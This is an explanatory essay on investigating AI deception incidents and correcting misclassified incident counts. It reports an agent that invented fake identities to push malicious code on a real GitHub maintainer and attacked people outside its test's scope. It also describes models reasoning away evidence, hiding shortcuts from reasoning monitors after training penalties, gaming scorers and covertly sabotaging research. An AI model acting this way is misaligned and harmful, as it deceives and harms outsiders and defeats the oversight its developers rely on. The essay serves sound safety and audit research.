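The logs and the traces left on GitHub are enough to establish what the model did. It invented several people who urged a real person to approve harmful code, and their only purpose was to make that person believe something false. AISI describes this as goal-directed deception that nobody had asked for. Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

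The motive is harder to establish. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", and deceiving a simulated character in a hacking game is a legitimate move. Nobody had told it to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access). In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside them. AISI said in its first account that it could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

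### What the model wrote as it worked

An agent's written reasoning sometimes provides evidence that it intended to deceive. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that acknowledged in its reasoning both an explicit rule and a way to comply with it, then broke the rule. It concealed the violation from the user and reasoned about the concealment. Such close agreement between reasoning and actions makes an innocent mistake much less likely, although one transcript can't show how often the behaviour occurs.

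The absence of incriminating reasoning is much weaker evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI later replayed the July incident with several models. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have missed the danger or noticed it without writing about it.

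A model's reasoning can also be wrong in a way that makes an attack look acceptable. In one replay, Mythos 5's reasoning included the observation that a real user was active in a public discussion, but then described the set-up as "presumably staged". A monitor that accepts such statements will classify the attack as a harmless exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's earlier incidents. They also cite an OpenAI figure that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, although the work was real.

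Training can remove the evidence. In October 2026 Google described the effects of accidentally applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from a small training run that was not part of any production model. They appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

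If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would report a modest improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would report a large one. Google also checked a comparable run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change.

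A penalty that doesn't target shortcuts can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training. The model learned to cheat while writing as though it were solving the problem. Anyone using a model's written reasoning to judge an incident therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, and incident databases do not record that.

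### Questions and replays

Investigators can also question the model afterwards. This takes little effort and can turn up facts they can check, but the model's answers may be wrong, as the Replit agent's "admission" may have been. Järviniemi and colleagues made such answers more useful by comparing them with what the model did when it had the same information.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the surrounding software periodically replaces the history with a summary. For their experiment, the researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then added up to 16 corrections stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.

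From there, they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. If it continued, a simulator answered its commands, so nothing it did could reach the internet. They ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels of correction, from none to 16.

After about four corrections, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 corrections, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

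Ignorance is a poor explanation for these results. The model had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion from them when asked. The facts changed its answers but not its actions, whereas a direct prohibition cut the attacks from 25 out of 25 runs to 3 out of 25. That drop is far too large to be luck, although with so few runs, the true rate of disobeying the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

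However, the replay doesn't prove that Mythos 5 "knew" it was harming someone while it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. The model would then have learned to give good answers without learning to apply them, which is a serious fault but different from lying about its beliefs. The edits also left contradictory statements in the summary, and the researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

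The wording of the question also mattered. Six of seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). An investigator who asked only one question could have reached quite a different conclusion about the other three of those six, depending on which question it was.

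Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should produce some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. It sometimes cited the site's 2026 dates as evidence, although the year was 2026.

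Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such mistakes, so lack of ability doesn't explain them either. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

To find out whether the July run was a one-off, they also built 100 new scenarios with simulated targets. In 60% of runs, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra tried this in 32% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and each of the other four models in 1% or less. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, whereas those of Opus 5 and several others were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

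Unlike a body in an autopsy, a model may recognise that it is being investigated, which weakens these comparisons. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% result may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also suspected an alignment test more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both had access to unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR for a third opinion, which is sensible because AISI ran the faulty test and Anthropic built the model.

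### Readings of internal activity

In principle, an investigator could avoid relying on the model's words by measuring the activity inside it. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on this activity, recorded while the model produces honest and deceptive text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

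Even so, they judged its performance insufficient as a robust defence. A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may be the topic, role-play or the mere mention of lying. In a case like the July incident, an investigator would want to distinguish deceiving a real person from playing a deceptive part in a game, but a probe trained on role-play could respond to both in the same way.

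Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than only reading it. If researchers suppress an internal pattern that seems to represent "this is a test" and the model misbehaves more, the pattern probably affected its conduct. Such experiments need access to the model's weights, so outside investigators usually depend on the developer. The researchers must also have identified the pattern correctly, and confirming that requires known cases of the behaviour, which are themselves hard to establish. For now, an internal reading is best treated as support for other evidence, like an unfamiliar laboratory test.

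### The sceptics' case

Some of the strongest criticism of this kind of research came from AISI itself, a year before the incident. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared studies of AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had striking stories, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim had largely been copying his teachers' signs.

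Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming repeats several mistakes. It relies on anecdotes that researchers or journalists pick out of many dull transcripts. Its experiments often lead the model towards scheming, for instance by telling it to pursue a goal at all costs and then leaving evidence that its overseers stand in the way. Many experiments lack a control condition that would show what the model does when it has nothing to gain from deception. Researchers also describe the results with words such as "wants", "knows" and "pretends", which assume the mental states that the experiments are supposed to test for.

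This objection is serious when applied to the July incident. The best-known story comes from one run out of 122. The exercise rewarded breaking in, the usual filters were off, and some of the prompts implied that no legitimate solution existed. A poker program that bluffs also gives its opponent a false belief to achieve a goal, and nobody calls that scheming. If Mythos 5 was continuing a familiar kind of text, in which a hacker in a game invents a few identities, "dishonesty" may describe its behavior no better than "language" described Nim's signing.

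The replay answers much of this. It has counts instead of an anecdote, comparisons between models, and a set of conditions that differ only in what the model was told. The set-up was permissive, but AISI had built it to measure hacking ability and had no reason to lead the model towards deceiving a stranger. The main findings also hold when stated in plainer words. For example, "motivated reasoning" can be restated as the claim that the model's errors all favoured continuing the task, which anyone with the transcripts can check.

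The sceptics are still right about some details. Järviniemi and colleagues drew up their list of 15 bad arguments after reading the models' answers, so the list did not test a prediction made in advance. They used Opus 5, another Anthropic model, both to run the simulations and to classify the results. The replay is also much better evidence of behaviour than of purpose. On present evidence, it is reasonable to say that Mythos 5 deceived or tried to deceive a real person to finish its task. Calling this scheming would require evidence of a covert goal, and the published findings suggest that the model was pursuing its assigned task instead.

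The target also matters, because the maintainer, unlike a poker player, had not agreed to a game in which people bluff. The maintainer was deceived in the same way whether or not the model had anything resembling an intention, so an incident record should include the deception even if that question is never settled.

### A scale for behaviour and motive

Coders of death records can use the ICD's codes for injuries and poisonings of undetermined intent to record an overdose without deciding whether it was suicide. An AI incident record could similarly include separate grades for the evidence of what the system did and the evidence of why it did it.

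| Grade | Behaviour: did the system give someone a false belief, or try to? | Motive: does the proposed explanation hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Full logs or surviving traces show it, and someone has checked them against what really happened | Replays or interventions support it over the main rival explanations, and awareness of the test is an unlikely cause |
| Probable | Incomplete logs agree with another independent source | The system's actions and at least one other kind of evidence support it, but a serious rival remains |
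| Possible | One person's account, or the system's own later statement | It fits the known facts or the system's written reasoning, but nobody has tested it |
| Not supported | Someone looked in adequate records and found nothing | Someone tested it and the evidence went against it |
| Not checked | Nobody has looked | Nobody has looked |

In the motive column, the coder must name an explanation, such as an error, completing the assigned task or pursuing a covert goal, and can grade several at once. "Possible" is deliberately a low grade. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their classifier to treat doubtful cases as mundane error, which guards against false alarms but makes doubtful cases indistinguishable from definite bugs. With separate grades, a coder can be equally cautious and still leave a case open to review.

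The grades below are suggestions based on the published evidence.

| Case | Behaviour | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the GitHub maintainer | Confirmed | Completing the task: probable |
| Agents altering transcripts before the Hugging Face break-in | Confirmed, for small tests | Fooling an automated scorer: probable |
| Haiku 4.5's tip to the Philadelphia police | Confirmed false message | Error in following the assigned exercise: possible |
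| Replit agent's fake data and rollback claim | Possible, because the public evidence comes largely from one user | Error: possible. Getting its work accepted: possible |

None of these would count as confirmed or probable scheming. A better candidate might be among the transcripts on Anthropic's alignment blog in which models covertly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. A replay could test that explanation by substituting an experiment the model doesn't object to, while keeping the task and the opportunities for sabotage the same. If the sabotage stopped, the objection would be a much more convincing explanation than incompetence.

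The scale also lets people who define deception differently use the same records. Someone who thinks a false belief in service of a goal is enough could count the first two cases, while someone who requires proof of intent could count neither. For either count to be reliable, the person grading the behaviour should assess the actions and their results before reading the model's reasoning, just as the pathologists in Mozambique examined samples without knowing the patient's history. Otherwise, a fluent explanation about a simulation could influence both grades.

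## Re-reading a sample and correcting the counts

Grades like these apply to one incident at a time. To correct a published total, someone has to re-read a sample of entries, compare the new labels with the old ones and work out how far off the total is. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular audits of AI incident databases for misclassification but does not give a procedure. Mortality researchers already have one, and most of its arithmetic is simple, but small errors matter a great deal when the category being counted is rare, as deception probably is in these databases.

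### The audit, step by step

Take an invented database of 10,000 incidents, of which 148 have the label "deception". An audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from every category, including the familiar ones.
2. Hide the old labels, along with any reasons the classifier gave for them.
3. Have at least two people code each entry independently, from the fullest evidence available.
4. Build a table of old labels against new ones.
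5. Use the table to correct the totals.

Re-reading only the 148 entries labeled as deception would take less work, but it would reveal only false alarms. The missed deceptions are under other labels, probably "malfunction" or "security breach". A sensible compromise is to re-read all 148 and a random tenth of the other 9,852, then count each entry from the second group ten times.

The coders' form should include deception even if the database's taxonomy doesn't. It should also let them mark an entry as undecided, so that the auditor can give a range for the total, as Kumar and colleagues did for their disputed records. When two coders disagree, they can use written criteria to agree on a label, but the auditor should keep their original answers. The agreed label is the reference standard, so it can't be more reliable than the evidence the coders had.

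Suppose that the coders confirm 100 of the 148 deceptions and find 30 more among the 985 other entries they read. Scaled up to the whole database, the table looks like this:

| Old label | Re-coded as deception | Re-coded as something else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 100 | 48 | 148 |
| Anything else | 300 | 9,552 | 9,852 |
| All | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The corrected total is 400 deceptions, or 4% of the database instead of 1.48%. Under the old labels, 100 of the 400 deceptions were correctly labeled (a sensitivity of 25%), as were 9,552 of the 9,600 other records (a specificity of 99.5%). The 300 missed deceptions are estimated from only 30 cases, so the true total could plausibly be between about 300 and 500.

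### Agreement beyond chance

Coders who rarely agree cannot provide a reference standard, so an audit should report how often its coders agreed. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when most entries clearly don't belong to the category being counted. If two people re-code 300 entries and each finds 6 deceptions, 3 of them the same, they agree on 294 entries, or 98%. But two people who each picked 6 entries at random would agree on about 96%.

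Cohen's kappa, the measure that Shaffer Shane and colleagues used in a weighted form, allows for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. This reflects the result much better than the observed agreement of 0.98, because the two people agreed on only half of the deceptions each had found.

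Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, ran a test of this kind on AI incident records. They had used a language model to classify how organisations responded to incidents in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Two people then re-coded 300 of the 6,893 classified records without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The researchers chose the sample so that rare categories appeared often enough to test. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them.

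Those are good scores, but they are averages over 32 categories. For one rare category, protections against conflicts of interest, kappa between the two people was only 0.17. An audit for deception should therefore publish the kappa for deception itself, since a high average could come entirely from easy categories such as face recognition or scams.

Two coders can also agree perfectly and both be wrong. In this study, the coders read a list of responses that the model had extracted from a news article, but not the article itself. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, 50 were not faithful to the source, mostly because the model had dropped a hedge or an attribution. If "the company reportedly disabled the tool" becomes "the company disabled the tool", every coder will make the same mistake. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove every classification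 correct. Anyone who re-reads news reports without the logs runs the same risk.

### Correcting one category

Auditors who sample the same database they want to correct can read the answer directly from the table. They need a formula to apply the error rates to entries nobody has re-read, such as next year's.

Let p be the true share of deceptions and q the share that the database reports. The reported deceptions come from two sources. Some are true deceptions that the labelling process caught, which make up p × sensitivity of the database. The rest are other incidents that it wrongly labelled, which make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). So:

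q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rafe and Das use this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With the figures from the table, it gives (0.0148 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0098 / 0.245, or 4%.

Now suppose the specificity was really 98.5%. The numerator becomes 0.0148 + 0.985 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so the formula implies there were no deceptions. With that specificity, 1.5% of ordinary incidents would get the label by mistake, which is enough to account for all 148.

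The difference between these two results is 5 versus 15 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary incidents, and coders cannot distinguish those rates with a small audit. If they re-read 300 ordinary incidents and find the deception label on 3, the specificity could plausibly be from about 97.1% to 99.8%.

The MIT labels have the same weakness. At most 8 of the 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's page are under the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals. A classifier with a specificity of 99.2% would put about 8 there even if the database contained no such incidents. If the classifier's sensitivity is low, the database could contain many more than 8. The pilot study of ten incidents was much too small to distinguish these possibilities.

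### How many records to read

Finding no deception in a few hundred re-read records does not show that a database contains none. If 1% of a large database were deceptions, a random sample of 300 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). After no hits in n records, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 records. The OECD's monitor has about 19,565 entries, so it could still contain nearly 200 deceptions if a random sample of 300 had none. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take a sample of 3,000 with no hits.

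Estimating sensitivity is harder still, because only the true deceptions count towards it. If 4% of the records in a database involve deception, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. Suppose the old labels had caught 3 of those 12. The estimated sensitivity is 25%, but values from about 5% to 57% are plausible. With specificity still at 99.5%, the formula gives a true share of 22% at the lower limit and under 2% at the upper.

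Rafe and Das found a more efficient design when they counted Texas car crashes in which the police officer's written account mentioned a pregnant person. Only about one account in a thousand mentions one. If they had applied the formula to all 5,018,079 accounts, a specificity of 99.9% would have produced about 5,000 false alarms, roughly as many as the true cases.

They used a word search to flag 6,840 accounts instead. A model read all of these, and people re-read a sample without seeing its answers. About 78% of the flagged accounts did mention a pregnancy, so the formula was safe to use within that group. To find what the word search had missed, the model also read 499,306 of the unflagged accounts. It picked 45, and people confirmed 14 of the 42 they checked, which implies about 148 missed cases across the state. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes.

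The sample contained no false alarms, but Rafe and Das still allowed for some in their calculation. Readers also found no pregnancies in another 1,446 accounts that the model had rejected, but Rafe and Das allowed for as many as 133 further cases statewide.

The editors of an AI database could copy this design by re-reading every hit from the phrase search described earlier and a large random sample of the remaining records. They should expect less agreement than in Texas, where kappa between two readers was 0.944, because it is much harder to judge whether an agent deceived someone than whether an account mentions a pregnancy.

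For the MIT labels, the simplest plan is to re-read every incident in the suspect category, lack of capability or robustness. There are 253, so one person spending 15 minutes on each would need about 63 hours. The other categories would still need a sample.

### Several causes at once

Mislabeling an incident lowers one category's count and raises another's, so correcting categories one at a time can produce totals that don't add up. Researchers who use verbal autopsies, the interviews with relatives, correct the counts for all causes together. They use a program to assign each death a cause based on the interview answers. For a smaller set of deaths, they also have diagnoses from tissue samples and laboratory tests, which they use to measure the program's errors.

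Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, give an invented example with two causes. The program correctly identifies 95% of deaths from cause A and 65% of deaths from cause B, and gives the rest the other label. It attributes 53% of all deaths to A and 47% to B. The true share of A must therefore satisfy:

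0.53 = 0.95 × p_A + 0.35 × (1 − p_A)

The solution is 30% for A and 70% for B, so the correction reverses their order.

With more causes, the error rates form a table called a misclassification matrix. Each row is a true cause, each column is a label, and the entry φ_ij is the share of deaths from cause i that get label j. Each reported share is then a mixture of the true ones:

q_j = φ_1j × p_1 + φ_2j × p_2 + … + φ_Cj × p_C

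Here C is the number of causes, so there are C equations for C unknown shares. Solving them directly often gives impossible shares, such as ones below zero, for the same reason that the single-category formula did. Fiksel and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that keeps every share between 0 and 100% and includes the uncertainty about the error rates in the result.

The method can correct the count for a cause that the programs usually miss. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, tested three programs on 1,379 deaths of newborns. The programs identified only 12% to 22% of the deaths from sepsis, meningitis and similar infections. When the researchers applied the measured error rates to a national survey in Mozambique, the estimated share of newborn deaths due to these infections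 rose from 26% to 58% (95% interval 47% to 68%). Such a large correction was possible because the errors followed a pattern, with the programs tending to put infection deaths under premature birth or complications of labour.

The errors arise partly because one of the programs picks the highest cause that fits from a ranked list, and sepsis is near the bottom. In a group of 61 infection deaths, 37 met the program's own criteria for sepsis, but it gave that label to only 2. The other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on the list. An AI classifier that allows only one label per incident could fail to record a lie in the same way, if another label also fits. *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (Gilbert, Fiksel and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the correction that accepts more than one probable cause per death.

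The matrix requires a lot of data. Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, had 570 deaths from six countries and only five causes, which left fewer than 4 deaths per cell. They reduced the number of rates to estimate by assuming that a program either recognises a cause or falls back on its favourite labels:

φ_ij = (1 − a_i) × α_j, for any wrong label j

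In this formula, a_i is the chance that the program recognises cause i, and α_j, its "pull" towards label j, is the chance that it assigns that label when it doesn't recognise the cause. For example, if an AI incident classifier recognises 10% of deceptions and has a pull of 0.7 towards "lack of capability", it files 63% of all deceptions under that label. For the 23 MIT subdomains, the formula would reduce the number of error rates to estimate from 506 to 45. Estimating them would still take far more than ten re-read incidents.

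All these corrections assume that error rates measured in one place apply in another. But for infections in newborns, the sensitivity of the program with the ranked list ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya. Researchers cannot check the assumption where they have no tissue samples. Likewise, error rates measured on news stories about chatbots may be quite wrong for coding agents, and a new generation of models could make last year's rates out of date.

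### The OWASP study

The most ambitious attempt to correct AI incident counts in this way concerns security. OWASP, the software-security organisation, publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, based mainly on experts' votes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by two leaders of the project (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), compares a pre-publication version of the 2026 ranking with real incidents.

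The study covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had a usable label. All but 342 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, and the rest came from AIAAIC. Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 candidate risks or marked them as out of scope. To measure the models' errors, one person re-read 1,200 incidents, and further checks by hand covered 323 classifications.

Lambros and Wilson report precision, the share of incidents under a label that belong there. It ranged from 93% for prompt injection (hidden or malicious instructions that take over a model) to 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which some systems store text. Precision was 31% for exposure of a system's hidden instructions, because attackers often expose them to write a better prompt injection. For one risk, the estimate of 33% was based on a single check, and the plausible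 range was 3% to 78%.

Their error model treats each count as a noisy measurement of an underlying rate. It uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than simple chance would produce. It also uses a range of plausible values for precision and for recall (another name for sensitivity), rather than a fixed value for each. They then draw 16,000 combinations of these values and rank the risks in each one, which gives every risk a range of possible ranks.

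Most of those ranges covered ten places or more. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it was 12th by incidents, with a range of 4th to 18th. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it was 2nd by incidents. Weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance.

### Which way the correction goes

In one passage, Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. A simple calculation gives the opposite result. The number of correctly labelled incidents equals the observed count times precision. It also equals the true count times recall. Therefore:

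true count = observed count × precision / recall

In the invented database, this is 148 × 0.676 / 0.25 = 400, as before. Low precision lowers the corrected count, and low recall raises it. Suppose 100 incidents have the vectors-and-embeddings label. Its precision is about 13%, so about 13 of them belong there. If recall is 50%, the corrected count is 26, far below the recorded 100. The correction would raise the count only if recall were below 13%.

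Elsewhere, the paper describes a moderate downward correction for categories with precision above 50%, and a larger, less certain one for those below. The claim about categories above 50% is right if recall is higher than precision, but 50% has no special significance. For example, the count for a category with 93% precision and 60% recall needs to be raised by more than half.

Large upward corrections could come from the model's assumption about recall. For the AIAAIC incidents, Lambros and Wilson had no measurements of precision and, for 16 of the 20 risks, none of recall. They assumed a precision averaging 50% and a recall of roughly 1%. At those averages, each recorded incident stands for about 50 real ones. They call the recall assumption conservative, but it greatly increases the estimated count. Applying both averages to deception could turn eight doubtful labels into an estimate of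 400 cases, even if nobody had read the incidents.

The reviewer's labels, which serve as the answer key, are also uncertain. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes, then looked at the votes and chose a final label. The first label differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time, but the final label differed in only 553 of the 1,200 cases (46%), so the reviewer switched to the models' answer on hundreds of incidents. Some of those changes were probably improvements, since the models' votes may have reflected details in the text that the reviewer had missed. Others may have been deference to the models. The models' apparent accuracy on the sample is about 25% by the first labels and 54% by the final ones, so the choice of labels matters more than anything in the error model. A second reader who hadn't seen the votes could have helped to settle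 which labels to use.

Lambros and Wilson call their use of a single reviewer, who was also the author of the ranking, the study's central limitation, and they have published both sets of labels. They also tested four large models, and none did better than the existing classifier. The classifier's ranking of the risks correlated closely with the reviewer's (0.918, where 1 is identical order). This makes the order of the list fairly convincing, as long as the reviewer was right, but it is less useful for working out how many deceptions there were.

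### A category that is not on the form

No formula can correct the count for a category that coders cannot choose. No incident gets that label, so its observed share and sensitivity are both 0, its specificity is 1, and the single-category formula becomes 0 / 0.

The matrix doesn't help. Suppose that a form offers only "error" and "attack", and that coders always label these two correctly. When they meet a deception, they call it an error 80% of the time and an attack 20% of the time. The published table shows 80% errors and 20% attacks. Each of these true mixtures would produce it:

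| Errors | Attacks | Deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 72% | 18% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% |

In the OWASP study, for example, about 38% of the incidents that the reviewer read belonged under none of the 20 risks, but the classifier behind the incident ranking never used "out of scope", so its recall for that category was zero. One of the newer models recognised about half of these out-of-scope incidents. Elsewhere, Lambros and Wilson count 2,394 incidents that the models' consensus put out of scope. That count and the zero recall probably refer to different classifiers.

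A category that is hardly ever used is nearly as bad as a missing one. The software described in *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) can correct the output of any classifier with fixed categories, but by default it does not correct a label if its rates in the matrix vary by less than 10 percentage points between true causes. If an AI classifier gave the deception label to 8% of deceptions and 0.5% of everything else, the software would not correct that label. This is sensible because dividing by such a small difference would magnify every error in the data.

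Re-reading a sample can still produce an estimate where the formulas fail. If coders include deception as a category on their own form and find it in 12 of 300 random records, the best estimate is that 4% of records involve deception, whatever categories the database uses. That estimate covers only the period they sampled, so they would need to read a new sample to update it.

### Who should re-code the laboratories' logs

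An audit inside an AI company would follow the same steps, with tickets in place of database entries and full logs in place of news reports. Employees know the systems best and can tell a broken testing tool from a strange decision by the model. But they also have the incentives described earlier, and they may remember how a colleague first coded the incident. It is probably best to pair an employee with an outsider, have them code the incidents separately, and publish how often they disagreed.

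Outsiders have recently gained the kind of access this would require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

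For an audit of labels, the agreed scope may matter more than the redactions. If the scope covers only incidents the company has already classified as safety problems, the assessors will never see the bug tracker, where misfiled deceptions are most likely to be. They need to draw the random sample themselves from every kind of ticket, including closed ones. The final table contains only counts, so it should need little redaction, although a company might argue that its total number of incidents is confidential. The two sides could avoid that dispute by agreeing, before anyone starts reading, that the assessors will publish the table and the numbers of tickets requested and withheld.

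Outsiders also face pressure, as METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report. Four organisations now work at OpenAI, so two of them could code the same sample without seeing each other's results. That would be a better safeguard than relying on any one of them to resist pressure.

Tickets cover only what somebody noticed, so assessors looking for unrecorded deception would have to sample the transcripts. Anthropic's search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read. If assessors read 3,000 of them at random and found no deception, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 481,000 transcripts.

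Models will have to do most of that reading, as Claude did for Anthropic's search. A Claude model judging other Claude models may accept the same bad arguments that they do. Assessors could reduce this risk by also running a model from another developer. People should then re-read a random sample of the transcripts that both models passed as harmless, because otherwise nobody can estimate how many deceptions the models missed.

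## Adding a category while keeping old and new counts comparable

If the coding form has no "deception" category, the lasting fix is to add one. But a new category takes cases from old ones, so published counts will change even if AI systems behave as before. Mortality statisticians face the same problem whenever the ICD changes, and US maternal death counts show that a well-meant addition can cause serious problems.

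### How a new cause gets into the ICD

A full revision is the slowest route. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report that the ICD has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900 to keep up with medicine. The gap can be longer, as in the United States, which used ICD-9 from 1979 to 1998. It switched in 1999 to ICD-10, which has about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000, after an American team had spent more than seven years preparing. Countries also switch at different times, and in 1994 four versions of the ICD were in use at once, according to *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*.

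A new disease may need a code before the next revision. American statisticians added codes for HIV in 1987, while ICD-9 was still in use. WHO keeps some ICD-10 codes empty for emergencies, and in early 2020 it assigned U07.1 to COVID-19 confirmed by a test and U07.2 to cases that doctors diagnosed without one. An empty code lets statisticians start counting a disease before anyone has decided where it belongs in the classification.

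A code is useful only if certifiers write something that leads coders to use it. In April 2020 WHO told certifiers to record COVID-19 whenever it had caused or contributed to a death, or they assumed it had. Even so, reported COVID-19 deaths fell far short of excess deaths. A form can also prompt the certifier. ICD-10 recommends asking whether a woman had been pregnant in the year before her death. The American version of that question is the main warning for designers of AI incident forms.

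### Coding the same deaths twice

To measure what a revision does to the counts, statisticians take one set of deaths and code it under both versions. For each cause they then calculate

comparability ratio = deaths under the new rules / deaths under the old rules

A ratio of 1 means that the total for that cause did not change. Anderson and colleagues used 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of the year's total, which already had ICD-9 codes. These are some of the ratios they found after coding the deaths again under ICD-10:

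| Cause | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.6957 | Coders now treat it as a consequence of many more conditions, and choose those instead |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | Coders choose HIV if the certificate lists both |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Gains and losses nearly cancel out |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | It now includes septic shock, and coders prefer it to pneumonia |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Coders no longer need a definitive diagnosis |

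Without the ratios, the change of rules would have looked like major medical progress. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. The ratio for the two diseases together is 0.6982, so the 1998 figure becomes 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144 under the new rules, which makes the real drop 0.7%.

The ratio for cancer shows only the net effect of many reclassified deaths. Cancer gained deaths that coders had previously assigned to pneumonia. It lost others to HIV because ICD-10 accepts that HIV can lead to any cancer. To see which deaths moved, a reader needs the full table of old codes against new ones.

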